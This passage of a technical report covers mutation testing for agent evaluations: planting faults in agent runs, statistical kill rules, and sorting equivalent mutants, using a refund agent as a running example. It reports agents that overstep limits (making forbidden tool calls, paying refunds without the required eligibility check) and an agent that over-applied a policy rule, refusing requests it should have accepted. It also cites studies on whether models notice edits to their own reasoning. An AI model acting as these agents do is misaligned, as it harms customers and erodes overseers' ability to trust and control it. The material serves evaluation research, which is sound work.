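The restocking-fee mutant, unlike the full-price one, has a reply that doesn't match its log. The reply is copied unchanged from the clean run, so it gives the refund as €108, while the log shows €120. This flaw affects 75 of Mohammadi's 300 mutants. When Mohammadi ran a real agent, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had paid.

A judge that reads the steps can flag the run by comparing the two amounts, without noticing that the eligibility check is missing. It may therefore seem better at detecting skipped steps than it is. The evaluator could correct the reply to €120, but then a judge that reads only the reply would no longer get the same input for both runs. Full-price orders avoid the problem because both amounts are €120.

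Edits to reasoning leave traces too. Another of Taşaltı and colleagues' edits deletes the last quarter of the reasoning and puts the final answer back on a new line, which leaves what they call "a visible seam". Changing one number is less obvious, but the next line may still use the old one. If the reasoning says 120 − 12 = 118 and the agent then refunds €108, the record returns to the right value without explanation. Carrying the 118 forward would remove the inconsistency, but it would also change the refund.

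In a live run, the agent may notice the edit. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) inserted text into models' earlier answers or thinking, favouring options the models normally rejected, such as blockbuster games over indie ones. When asked whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged untouched text. With the strongest prompting tested, it identified 95% of insertions in its thinking. Models simply asked to continue a conversation almost never mentioned a replaced turn, but the edit may still have had an effect. Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference even when it did not identify the text as foreign.

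Some of the clues were unrelated to the meaning of the messages. In one experiment, the testing software had inserted hidden formatting tags, which Claude Opus 4.5 cited as evidence that the messages were not its own. Removing the tags changed how often it made that claim.

Models seem to have more trouble spotting deleted reasoning steps than inserted ones. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four open models that one step of their reasoning had been altered and asked them to find it. On one set of exam questions, the models located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5–89.5% of cases, but a deleted or paraphrased step in less than 10%. An evaluator who needs the fault to affect the run can also alter a tool's answer instead of the model's words, so that the model's turns contain only text it wrote.

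### Fixed edits and faults written by a language model

A fixed edit follows a rule written in code, such as "delete the eligibility call" or "swap two digits". It takes almost no compute, and the evaluator knows where the fault is. The same random seed always produces the same mutant. For narrow tasks, such rules can reproduce most of the errors models make. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), a rule-based injector could reproduce 95–99% of the calculation errors that three models made in multiplication.

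Faults planted as fixed text are less varied. All of Mohammadi's unsupported claims come from a set of four sentences. The judge that checked each step flagged the sentence about a voucher all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 appearances. The miss rate therefore depends on how often each sentence was used.

A language model can write a fault to suit the run. In *Aegis*, the model might put an infinite loop in a program or a plausible miscalculation in a mathematics problem. In *FLAWS* (2025), a model inserts errors that undermine a scientific paper's main claims. It returns the original passage, the altered passage and an explanation, so the error's location is still known. Some models occasionally refused to write false scientific content.

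Model-written faults can stand out from the surrounding text. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people rated 50 contradictions that a model had planted in papers. They judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. Model-written faults can also be too simple. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), reviewers mistook 83.7% of model-written programs for students' work, but the model's bugs were mostly clean, single mistakes and less varied than real students' errors.

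A model can also aim a fault at a particular check. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) asked models to write bugs for 164 small programming problems. When the models couldn't see the tests, 68–87% of their mutants ran but failed the existing tests, but when they could, the best model produced only 4 such mutants. An evaluator could show a model an outcome check and ask for faults that would pass it. This is a good way to find blind spots, but it can't measure a miss rate, because the model has chosen faults it expects the check to miss. To measure a miss rate, the evaluator should choose the operators and the steps to change before seeing any of the check's verdicts, and keep every valid mutant whether or not it changes the outcome.

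The two methods can also work together. A model can propose the false claim or wrong argument, while ordinary code makes the edit, replays the tool calls and confirms that nothing else changed. People can then check a sample of the results for signs of editing, as raters did for *Beyond Imitation*.

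## Deciding when a planted fault counts as caught

An ordinary program gives the same output every time, so one failed test is enough to count a planted fault as caught. An agent's output can vary between runs, so it might have failed a task even without the planted fault. The evaluator therefore needs a rule for deciding which failures count.

The problem arises when the mutated agent has to run again, or when the check is a language model that may judge the same record differently each time. Using a fixed rule to check an edited record avoids the problem, because neither the record nor the verdict can vary.

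### Why one failed run is not enough

Software testers know a mild form of this problem as flaky tests, which sometimes fail on unchanged code. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook, points out that mutation testing relies on the assumption that the mutation caused the failure whenever a suite passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. Flaky tests break that assumption. In *FlakiMe* (2019), Cordy, Rwemalika and colleagues made tests fail at random to measure the effect. A 5% chance of random failure changed mutation scores by only 2–4%.

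Agents vary much more from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each problem, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

Setting the model to always choose the most probable next word did not remove the variation, partly because of rounding and the way servers process requests together. In two runs with this setting, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

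Suppose an agent passes each of 20 tasks 90% of the time. An unaltered copy of that agent has an 88% chance of failing at least one task (1 − 0.9²⁰). If one failure counted as a kill, the suite would usually flag the unaltered copy as faulty.

### Three kill rules and one example

The simplest remedy is a majority vote. Kahani and Bagherzadeh run each test three times and count a mutant as killed if at least two of its runs differ from the original's usual behaviour. A clean agent that fails a task 10% of the time has a 2.8% chance of failing at least two of three runs. Over 20 such tasks, the chance of at least one false kill is still 43%.

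A majority vote also misses faults that cause failures less than half the time. If a mutant fails a task in 40% of runs, the chance that most runs fail is 35% with three runs. It drops to 13% with 20 runs, because the observed failure rate tends to get closer to 40% as the number of runs grows.

A significance test compares the two pass rates directly. One of Bhardwaj's conditions for a kill is that the pass rates differ by at least a chosen minimum, with a p-value below a chosen level. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the mutation had no effect.

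Suppose the original refund agent passes 18 of 20 runs on a task and a mutant passes 12 of 20. Together they fail 10 of 40 runs. If the mutation had no effect, any 10 of the 40 runs were equally likely to be the failures. Fisher's exact test counts the ways in which two or fewer of those failures could fall among the original's runs:

[C(20,0)·C(20,10) + C(20,1)·C(20,9) + C(20,2)·C(20,8)] / C(40,10) ≈ 0.032

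Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. A two-sided test also counts equally extreme results in the other direction, which doubles the figure to about 0.065. The mutant therefore survives at the 5% level despite a 30-point drop. If it had passed 11 runs instead of 12, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.031 and the test would have killed it.

A third rule requires a minimum drop and a bootstrap interval that excludes zero. The evaluator repeatedly resamples the observed results with replacement, recalculates the drop each time, and takes the middle 95% of those drops as the interval. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) uses this rule with a minimum drop of 10 points. The table applies each rule to the refund example.

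| Rule | Original 18/20, mutant 12/20 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Both pass most runs | Survives |
| Two-sided Fisher test, 5% level | p ≈ 0.065 | Survives |
| One-sided Fisher test, 5% level | p ≈ 0.032 | Killed |
| Drop above 10 points, 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero | Drop of 30 points, interval roughly 5 to 55 | Killed |

The two Fisher tests differ because the one-sided version tests only whether the mutant is worse. The bootstrap is less conservative than Fisher's test with samples this small. Any of these rules can be reasonable, but an evaluator who chooses one after seeing the results can choose whether the fault counts as caught.

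A non-significant result in the two-sided test doesn't show that the check missed the fault, since 20 runs may be too few to tell. Bhardwaj's test for regressions allows for this by returning "inconclusive" when the difference is not significant and the sample is too small to detect the drop of interest.

Bhardwaj also counts a mutant as killed if the distribution of its outputs or steps changes, for example because the mutant uses different tools. This can detect a change even when the pass rate stays the same. But an evaluator measuring an outcome check has to leave this condition out, because the check doesn't use the agent's steps.

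### False kills, missed kills and cost

An evaluator can submit an unaltered copy of the agent as if it were a mutant to find out how often a rule reports a fault by chance. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, did this with networks that recognise handwritten digits, where the randomness comes from training. The rule they tested compared 20 trained copies of the original with 20 of the mutant, and counted the mutant as caught if the p-value was below 0.05 and the difference was at least half a standard deviation. They repeated the comparison many times with different copies.

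| Training data removed | Comparisons that killed the mutant |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3% | 13% |
| 9% | 45% |
| 12% | 47% |
| 19% | 85% |
| 31% | 100% |

Two evaluators who each trained their own copies of the 9% mutant would disagree about half the time on whether the test set had killed it.

The chance that a rule kills a mutant that really is different is its statistical power. If the refund agent's true pass rates are 90% for the original and 60% for the mutant, the two-sided Fisher test on 20 runs of each has a power of only about 49%. For a one-sided test, Bhardwaj gives the approximate number of runs needed of each version as

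n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² · [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] / (p − p′)²

where p and p′ are the two pass rates, α is the significance level, 1 − β is the power, and z is the matching point on the normal curve. At the 5% level with 80% power, detecting a drop from 90% to 60% takes 23 runs of each version, and a drop from 90% to 80% takes 155. A two-sided test needs about a quarter more.

Using many tasks also makes false alarms more likely. If a significant drop on any one of 50 tasks kills the mutant, and each task has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unaltered agent has a 92% chance of being killed. The Holm correction, which Bhardwaj applies when testing several tasks together, prevents this by requiring the smallest of the 50 p-values to be no more than 0.001. Meeting that threshold takes many more runs per task.

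Alternatively, the evaluator can combine the tasks into one pass rate, but a fault that affects only a few tasks barely changes that rate. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point change on their 500 problems takes about nine runs for each agent, and detecting a one-point change takes 36.

The total cost grows with the product of the number of mutants, tasks and repeats. Bhardwaj estimates that one check of 50 tasks with 100 repeats would cost $25,000–75,000 at $5–15 per run. A sequential test lowers the cost by evaluating the evidence after each run and stopping when it is clear enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this cut the number of runs by 78%. The stopping limits have to account for the repeated checks, because an evaluator who stops once an ordinary p-value falls below 0.05 will produce extra false kills.

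Evaluators can also save money by comparing every mutant with the same runs of the original agent, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh do, but an unlucky set of original runs will then distort every comparison. Leaving out the original is worse. Luong and Sanyal (2026), in *REGATTA*, planted five faults at once in each agent and did not run an unaltered agent. When they repeated the runs for one group of insurance tests, 91.7% of the verdicts on whether a suite exposed a fault stayed the same. But even when a failure is repeatable, the unaltered agent may fail the same way, and they acknowledge that their detection rates do not isolate the effect of a mutation.

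A rule's false kills and missed kills are best reported together, because making a rule stricter usually reduces one and increases the other. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether to accept updates to an agent, reports both for 300 harmful and 300 harmless edits. The version that used only outcomes rejected 13% of the harmless edits and missed 20% of the harmful ones. The full method reduced these rates to 8% and 11%.

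### The mutation score with repeated runs

Let M be the number of mutants left after removing the equivalent ones, and let Kᵢ be 1 if the chosen rule kills mutant i and 0 if it doesn't. The mutation score is

score = (K₁ + K₂ + … + K_M) / M

Repeating the whole experiment with a random agent could change some of the Ks. If κᵢ is the probability that the rule kills mutant i, the expected score is the average of the κs.

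This makes the score depend on the number of runs. Suppose every mutant lowers the pass rate on one task from 90% to 60%, and the evaluator uses the two-sided Fisher test. The expected score is about 0.49 with 20 runs of each version and close to 1 with 100, even though the tests and faults haven't changed. A score means little unless the evaluator reports the kill rule and the number of runs. Some mutation testing of neural networks avoids a yes-or-no decision. For example, *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) records the share of repeated training runs in which a test input kills the mutant.

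An evaluator can also calculate a score for each operator. If operator o produced n_o of the N mutants and has a score of s_o, then

pooled score = Σ (n_o / N) · s_o

The operator with the most mutants therefore has the most influence on the pooled score. Suppose a suite kills 90% of mutants with a deleted step and 20% of those with a false claim. With 10 mutants of each kind, the pooled score is 55%. With 10 deleted steps and 90 false claims, it drops to 27%, only because the evaluator planted more of the faults the suite tends to miss.

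### Mutating ten multi-agent workflows

In a large-scale study, Kahani and Bagherzadeh took ten workflows built with OpenAI's software for connecting agents, together containing 49 agents and 47 tools, and ran them with gpt-4.1-mini. The fourteen operators described in the previous section generated 1,873 mutants. They limited the number of mutants per operator in each workflow, which left 1,084, and tested these in 29,601 agent runs.

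They used three kill criteria, each with the majority vote described above:

- **Coordination:** the mutant uses different tools, makes different hand-overs or triggers different restrictions.
- **Outcome:** the mutant completes a task that the original could not, or the reverse, or its sequence of tool calls and hand-overs changes.
- **Safety:** the mutant successfully makes a tool call that the original workflow forbids.

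Each test was a user request written to exercise one element of a workflow, such as reaching an agent or attempting a forbidden call. The four suites differed only in which of the 403 elements they covered. The task-success suite had one test for reaching each agent and one for each agent's use of a tool. It imitated the coverage of a typical agent benchmark but was not taken from one.

| Suite | Coordination | Outcome | Safety |
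|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick checks, near the entry agent | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Random 10% of elements | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Task success | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| All elements (reference) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The task-success suite caught only about half of the mutants that could make a forbidden call. In the airline workflow, for example, the question-answering agent changed seats only some of the time after the ban on doing so was lifted. If no test includes a request for that agent to change a seat, the suite catches the fault only if the agent changes one unprompted.

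The safety scores may be too low because a majority vote is unsuited to forbidden calls. The original workflow blocks these calls every time, so a single successful call proves that something has changed. Under the two-of-three rule, a mutant that makes a forbidden call in only one run survives.

The outcome criterion is broader than what this report calls an outcome check, because it also includes the sequence of steps. A mutant that reaches the same result through different tool calls counts as killed. With the same tests and mutants, a check based only on task completion could therefore score no higher than the outcome criterion's 0.563, and might score far lower.

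The reference suite scores 1.000 by construction, because it contains the full set of tests and Kahani and Bagherzadeh include a mutant in the denominator only if at least one of those tests kills it. For the coordination criterion, this leaves 983 of the 1,084 mutants. The other 101 may have been harmless, or the tests may have missed them. If all 101 were real faults, the reference suite would score 0.91 and the task-success suite 0.51. The reference suite is also larger, with 13 tests to the task-success suite's 5 in the airline workflow, so it has more chances to catch a fault and more chances of a false kill.

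Scores varied widely between operators. Under the outcome criterion, the task-success suite killed every mutant with a removed agent but only 20% of those with a removed restriction. The quick checks also did worst on removed restrictions, killing 28% of those mutants. The random suite killed 19% of the mutants with a removed restriction and only 11% of those with broken tools.

The task-success suite's low score for removed restrictions (20%) is weak evidence of how often it would miss an agent using a forbidden tool, because removing a restriction alone leaves the tool unusable and so can never lead to a forbidden call. The mutants that did make forbidden calls came from two other operators, one that moved a tool from the forbidden list to the allowed list and one that redirected an agent to a forbidden tool. Under the outcome criterion, the suite killed 57% of the mutants with a tool moved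 to the allowed list.

The choice of operators also affects the overall result. The task-success suite's pooled outcome score is 0.563, but a simple average of its fourteen operator scores is 0.598. Redirected tools contribute 154 mutants to the pooled score, while reversed hand-overs contribute 35. These counts depend on how many places in each workflow could be changed and on limits the researchers set, so they don't measure how often developers make either mistake.

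### Seven regressions and a ceiling on detection

Yadav's pilot study examines a different limit, the number of tests that a fault can affect. It uses the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. A language model generated 90 test scenarios from the airline policy, three for each of 30 requirements: a routine case, an edge case, and one with a difficult but harmless customer. Yadav compared this suite with 50 tasks written by hand.

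Yadav then made seven changes to the airline agent, each based on a kind of failure that developers have reported:

- deleting a rule about cancellations within 24 hours
- reversing a condition in the policy
- removing the tool that cancels reservations
- renaming a parameter of a tool
- telling the agent to transfer every customer to a human
- cutting the policy to its first 40%
- cutting the conversation history to the last four turns

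Each version of the agent ran once on every task. A change counted as detected if the pass rate dropped by more than 10 points and the interval excluded zero. The generated suite detected one of the seven changes, the one to the transfer rule, and the handwritten suite detected none. Yadav fixed the threshold in advance, but the result depended on it. Renaming the parameter lowered the generated suite's pass rate by exactly 10 points, so that change did not count. With a threshold of 5 points, the generated suite would have detected both changes, and with 15 points, neither.

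Coverage explains many of the misses. Suppose a suite has N tasks, and b of the tasks that a fault affects passed before the change. Even if the fault makes all b of them fail, it can lower the suite's pass rate by at most

ceiling = b / N

Removing the cancellation tool affected 7 of the 50 handwritten tasks, but the original agent had passed only 3 of those. The removal could therefore have lowered the pass rate by at most 6 points (3/50) through these tasks, which is below the 10-point threshold. All 3 tasks failed after the change, but the overall pass rate rose from 25/50 to 27/50 because the agent happened to do better on other tasks.

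An evaluator can calculate the ceilings before planting any faults. Yadav could identify the affected tasks for five of the seven changes. Only the shortened policy had a ceiling above the threshold on the generated suite. If only effects on those tasks count, the suite could kill at most one of the five changes, for a mutation score of 0.2, however well its checks worked. The ceiling for the deleted cancellation rule was zero because no generated scenario tested that rule.

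A high ceiling doesn't guarantee detection either. Shortening the policy affected 51 of the 90 generated scenarios and had a ceiling of 49 points, but the pass rate fell by only 2 points.

Scoring only the affected tasks makes small faults easier to see. On the 7 handwritten tasks that involved cancellations, removing the tool lowered the pass rate by 43 points, with an interval of 14 to 86. Yadav chose this analysis after seeing the main results, and then ran each of these tasks three more times. The altered agent passed none of its 21 runs and the original passed only 3, all on the same task, so the drop was 14 points. Two of the original's three earlier passes had been lucky. The bootstrap did not capture this variation between runs because it resampled tasks that had each run only once. Repeating the runs would have been affordable, since all 1,120 airline conversations cost $3.17 to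 run and judge.

Looking at the affected tasks also showed that a planted fault can raise the pass rate. After Yadav deleted the 24-hour cancellation rule, the agent's pass rate on the 13 affected handwritten tasks rose by 31 points. The original agent had been applying the rule too widely and refusing requests it should have accepted. A two-sided test could detect this change, but a test that counts only drops would miss it.

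The ceiling applies only to effects on the tasks that the evaluator has linked to the fault. Only 9 of the 90 scenarios in the generated suite mentioned transfers, so the instruction to transfer every customer had a ceiling of 10 points there, but the pass rate fell by 14. The instruction changed the agent's behaviour much more widely than in those 9 scenarios. On the handwritten tasks, the share of conversations with a transfer rose from 36% to 84%.

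Detection also depended on the type of check. On the generated scenarios with an end-state comparison, the transfer instruction caused no detectable drop in pass rates. In many of these scenarios, the correct outcome was to leave the database unchanged, and an agent that transfers the customer without doing anything else also leaves it unchanged. When a model judged the conversations instead, pass rates fell by 22 points in the airline tasks and 20 in retail.

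## Equivalent mutants: telling harmless changes from missed faults

When a mutant survives, either the check missed a fault or there was no fault to catch. The check's verdict is the same in both cases, so someone has to sort the surviving mutants into missed faults and harmless changes before a mutation score is much use as a measure of the check.

Suppose an evaluator plants 200 changes in the refund agent's runs, some in finished records and some in live runs. An outcome check kills 120 of the mutants and passes 80. If E of the survivors are equivalent,

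score = 120 / (200 − E)

The score is 0.60 if none of the 80 survivors is equivalent and 1.00 if they all are. Until someone examines them, we can't tell whether the check is mediocre or perfect.

### Why no program can sort every mutant

Even for ordinary programs, no procedure can recognise every equivalent mutant. *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin* (2018) traces this to the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program ever stops. For any program Q that needs no input, we can write a second program that runs Q and then returns 1, and a mutant of it that returns 2 instead. A test can tell these two versions apart if Q eventually stops, but if Q runs forever, neither returns anything, so they are equivalent. A procedure that recognised every equivalent mutant could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

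Many individual cases are still easy. Papadakis, Jia and colleagues, in *Trivial Compiler Equivalence*, compile the original and the mutant. If the resulting files are identical, the two must behave the same way. But Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, estimate that this method finds only about 5% of equivalent mutants in Java projects. They wrote ten analyses aimed at common patterns, such as a changed comparison that has no effect because a value is never negative, and these found about 29%.

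Another clue is whether the mutation changes which statements run. In *Covering and Uncovering Equivalent Mutants*, Schuler and Zeller (2013) found that mutants that did so were more likely to be real faults. For an agent, the closest parallel is a change in its tool calls, but this is a weaker clue because an unaltered agent's calls also vary from run to run.

### How many survivors are equivalent

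Schuler and Zeller manually examined 20 surviving mutants from each of seven Java programs. Of the 140 mutants, 63 (45%) were equivalent, and the share ranged from 25% to 70% across programs. Examining a mutant took about 15 minutes on average and 130 at most. About 57% of mutations that changed data, such as by replacing a number, were equivalent, compared with about 30% of those that changed which code ran.

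Equivalent mutants made up only 7.4% of all the mutants, killed and surviving. Their share of the survivors is higher because no test can kill them. In an example from Kushigian and colleagues, 5% of all mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 80%, so 25% of the survivors are equivalent. Better tests would raise that share further, and if the tests caught every real fault, all the survivors would be equivalent.

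Mutants written by a language model have the same problem. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) had a model write privacy bugs for the company's apps. They examined 381 mutants that passed the existing tests and found that 137 (36%) were equivalent. In 93 of the 381, the model had only added a comment, which sometimes described a bug that the code did not contain.

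The same model found only 47% of equivalent mutants when asked to spot them. Removing the added comments and discarding identical files beforehand raised this to 96%. An evaluator who uses a model to plant faults in agent runs could also mistake a harmless change for a fault if a thought mentions an error that appears nowhere else in the run.

Meta's engineers never have to sort equivalent mutants from real faults, because the system shows them only new tests that have already killed a mutant. Equivalent mutants merely waste some computing time. That works for a company that wants better tests, but an evaluator who wants a miss rate still needs to know how many of the mutants were real faults.

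*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) reports that developers at Google initially judged 85% of the mutants they saw to be unproductive. Unproductive mutants include equivalent mutants and also those that a test could kill but shouldn't. For example, one mutant changes the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16. A test could detect the difference in memory use, but it would be testing how the code currently works instead of what it is supposed to do. Google used developers' feedback to stop generating such mutants, which raised the productive share from 15% to 89%.

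### One survivor under three specifications

Even in software, whether a mutant is equivalent depends on which differences count. Kushigian and colleagues had to decide how to classify a mutant that returns the same value but takes ten times as long. They chose a definition of equivalence that ignores timing and considers only what a test can observe through the program's ordinary interfaces.

Whether an agent mutant counts as equivalent can depend on the definition of equivalence. In the refund mutant from earlier sections, the agent pays €120 without checking eligibility, but the order happens to be eligible and the reply is the same as in the clean run.

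If only the result matters, this mutant is equivalent. The customer received the right amount and an accurate reply, so a check that rejected the run would raise a false alarm.

If the written procedure is binding, the mutant is a missed fault, because the procedure requires a passed eligibility check before any refund and the agent issued the refund without one.

If the method must also work on other inputs, the evaluator has to test it on some. Replaying the same five calls on an order whose return window has closed would pay that customer too, so the mutant is again a missed fault, this time because its method fails on another input. An agent that skipped the eligibility tool but correctly compared the purchase date with the policy for every order would have a working method, even though it would still break the procedure.

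The study of multi-agent workflows by Kahani and Bagherzadeh shows how much the denominator can depend on what the tests check. Of their 1,084 mutants, the full set of tests could kill 983 by checking for changes in coordination, 1,010 by checking task completion and the sequence of steps, and only 177 by checking for forbidden tool calls. They also broke tools in 80 mutants. None of these 80 could produce a forbidden call, but 62 changed the agent's steps or whether it completed its task.

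### The shortcut that makes any check look perfect

Sorting by hand is slow, so it is tempting to assume that a mutant the check didn't notice must be harmless. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove that this makes the measurement worthless. Let D be the set of faulty mutants. Then

miss rate = (mutants in D that the check passes) / (all mutants in D)

If the evaluator removes from D every mutant that the check passes, no misses are left in the numerator, so the miss rate is zero however poor the check is. A check that caught only 1 of our 200 mutants would score 1 out of 1, because the evaluator would discard the other 199 as equivalent.

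Bhardwaj and colleagues note that competent studies avoid this by judging equivalence against the specification. Their own remedy is to label each mutant before running any check on it. The rule that makes the edit also determines whether the mutant is faulty, so the check's verdict can't affect the denominator.

They applied this to checks that decide whether an agent has finished a piece of work, such as a contract or a set of accounts. One check accepted a ledger with every entry deleted, because an empty ledger balances. The shortcut would have classified that mutant as harmless.

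Faults can also drop out of the miss rate's denominator by accident. At one stage, 84 of the study's 233 rule-made mutants led to a report that the check had failed to run, usually because the mutation had left a file empty or malformed. The software excluded these mutants from the calculation, and the miss rate looked perfect.

The researchers used 209 faulty mutants to guide repairs to the checks, and the repaired checks caught all of them. Fixed rules had produced 171 of these mutants, and AI agents that had not seen the checks had produced the other 38. But when the researchers applied a new family of edits without changing the checks again, the miss rate was 23.3%.

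Labels assigned in advance can still be wrong. One of the AI agents changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and reported that the invoice no longer matched its order. The quantities are equal, so the check was right to pass it. Bhardwaj and colleagues kept the case in their data as a known labelling error, but they had not yet reviewed a sample of the rule-made labels against the specification.

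A milder version of the shortcut discards only the mutants that survive a much larger set of tests. *Cerebro* (2021) ran developers' tests and automatically generated ones, then assumed that any mutant that survived both was equivalent. That assumption is reasonable when the additional tests can detect faults that the original ones missed. It doesn't work when all the tests are outcome checks, because none of them examines the steps. The mutant that skips the eligibility check would survive them all, and the evaluator would discard it as harmless.

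### A procedure for sorting survivors

Once the specification is fixed, an evaluator can put each survivor through the questions below, stopping at the first yes.

| Question | Class | Who or what decides | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the run the same as the clean run? | Identical behaviour | Code that compares the two records | Equivalent |
| Did the agent break a rule without correcting it in time? | Silent violation | A fixed rule applied to the tool log, or a person if the rule needs interpretation | Missed fault |
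| Did the agent make an error and correct it in time? | Repaired fault | The tool log, with a person for unclear cases | Equivalent |
| Would the same method fail on other inputs? | Fragile success | New runs on different cases | Missed fault if the specification covers other inputs |
| None of these | Harmless variation | A person who reviews a sample | Equivalent |

If only the result matters, every survivor with the right result is an equivalent mutant, and none is a violation or a fragile success.

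A mutant may behave identically to the original because the edit changed nothing, as when an operator swaps the two digits of 11, or because the run never reached the change. If a mutant lets an agent use a forbidden tool but the agent never tries to, the run contains no fault for an outcome check to miss. The mutant still counts against the test suite, which should have included a request that might lead the agent to use the tool.

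When the specification names the required call, a fixed rule can find a silent violation by searching the log, for example for a passed eligibility check before the refund. Deciding whether the evidence supports a statement in the reply usually takes a person or a model with access to the records. A model that sorts survivors should not be the judge whose miss rate the evaluator is measuring, because that judge is likely to classify the changes it has just passed as harmless.

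In a fragile success, the agent follows every written rule but uses a method that works only in some cases. For example, if no rule mentions order numbers, the agent might refund the customer's most recent order without checking the order number. This works for a customer with one order but may fail for a customer with two.

No number of successful cases proves that a method always works, and the choice of new cases matters more than their number. If a method fails on 5% of orders, 20 random orders have only a 64% chance of including a failure (1 − 0.95²⁰), whereas a single test of a customer with two orders might reveal the fault.

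Harmless variation includes reading the policy before looking up the order, or wording the reply differently. Any fault that the earlier questions missed will also be classed as harmless variation, so the evaluator should check some of these runs even if the rest are sorted automatically.

### Estimating the score from a sample

Sorting all 80 survivors would take 20 hours at 15 minutes each, so the evaluator can sort a random sample of 40 instead. Suppose the sample contains 3 runs with identical behaviour, 5 harmless variations, 2 repaired faults, 24 silent violations and 6 fragile successes. If both the procedure and performance on other orders matter, the first three groups are equivalent, which makes 10 of the 40. That suggests about 20 equivalent mutants among the 80 survivors, and a score of 120/180, or 0.67.

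The same sample gives different scores under other specifications:

| What the specification requires | Equivalent in the sample | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| The right result | 40 of 40 | 120/120 = 1.00 |
| The right result and the written procedure | 16 of 40 | 120/168 = 0.71 |
| Both, and a method that works on other orders | 10 of 40 | 120/180 = 0.67 |

For the strictest specification, a 95% interval for the number of equivalent mutants among the 80 survivors runs from 13 to 29. It excludes totals so high that a sample would contain 10 or fewer equivalent mutants less than 2.5% of the time, and totals so low that it would contain 10 or more less than 2.5% of the time. The score therefore lies between 120/187 and 120/171, or 0.64 and 0.70. Sorting half the survivors reduced the range from 40 points to 6, though the interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the sorting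 is correct.

Equivalence rates vary by mutation operator, so it helps to sample each operator separately. When a procedure is binding, deleting a required step is a fault in every finished record, so nobody needs to inspect those mutants one by one.

The calculation also assumes that none of the 120 killed mutants is equivalent. For an ordinary program, a reliable kill proves that the mutant is not equivalent. But a model judge may reject a harmless rewording, and that false alarm should not count as a kill. If 12 of the 120 were harmless, the estimate would drop to 108/168, or 0.64. The evaluator should therefore inspect some killed mutants too, unless their labels were fixed in advance.

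### When raters disagree

People often misjudge whether a mutant is equivalent. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser, 2024) examines a game in which university students write mutants and tests. A player whose mutant is challenged must either submit a test that kills it or accept that it is equivalent. Players accepted 1,000 mutants as equivalent, but 658 of those mutants were not. Some players may have accepted equivalence just to get back to the game.

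Straubinger and colleagues also cite an older experiment in which competent programmers classified 80% of mutants correctly. They called 12% of the killable mutants equivalent and 33% of the equivalent ones killable. At those error rates, programmers would label about 10 of our sample of 40 equivalent, which matches the true number because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. But more than a third of those would be real faults, and a developer using the labels to decide what to fix would overlook them. If only 2 of the 40 were equivalent, the mistakes would no longer cancel out, and the same programmers would label about 6 equivalent.

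A precise definition probably helps. Kushigian and colleagues used one to examine 1,992 mutants, and were unsure of only about 2%, which they resolved through discussion. Each project had a single rater, though, so this figure reflects how often raters doubted their own judgments. Two raters working separately might have disagreed more often.

For agent runs, at least two people should label the same sample independently. Survivors have all passed the check, which could make raters more likely to accept them, so it helps to mix in clean runs and killed mutants without telling the raters which are which.

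Some disagreements between raters are about what happened, such as whether a second lookup was a repair or a coincidence, and the tool log may settle them. Others are about what the specification requires, such as whether the agent must read the policy before every refund or may rely on a copy from earlier in the conversation. Further study of the run won't settle these. The developer has to choose a rule, and the raters then have to relabel every run it affects.

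If the raters still disagree about some mutants, the evaluator can calculate the score twice, counting those mutants first as missed faults and then as equivalent. For example, if the raters agree that 8 of the 40 are equivalent but disagree about 4 more, the estimate lies between 0.65 (120/184) and 0.68 (120/176).

### Is a right answer by any route good enough?

A developer might object that most of this sorting is unnecessary because the customer has the right refund and the agent doesn't need to show its working. τ-bench compares only end states because valid conversations vary so much. Petrović and colleagues warn that tests tied to the current implementation are brittle and cause false alarms. A list of compulsory steps could likewise penalise an agent for taking a shorter, equally safe route. Many process errors may be trivial, like most of those in the correct-answer physics solutions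 discussed in a later section. If someone can fully verify each result before relying on it, as with a computer-checked proof, how the agent reached it hardly matters.

In most agent evaluations, though, the developer uses a sample of results to predict how the agent will treat other customers. An agent that pays every request will pass every test with an eligible order, but it will also pay customers who are not eligible.

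Sometimes an agent's steps do harm even when the outcome is correct. For example, an agent that opens another customer's records while issuing a correct refund has violated that customer's privacy.

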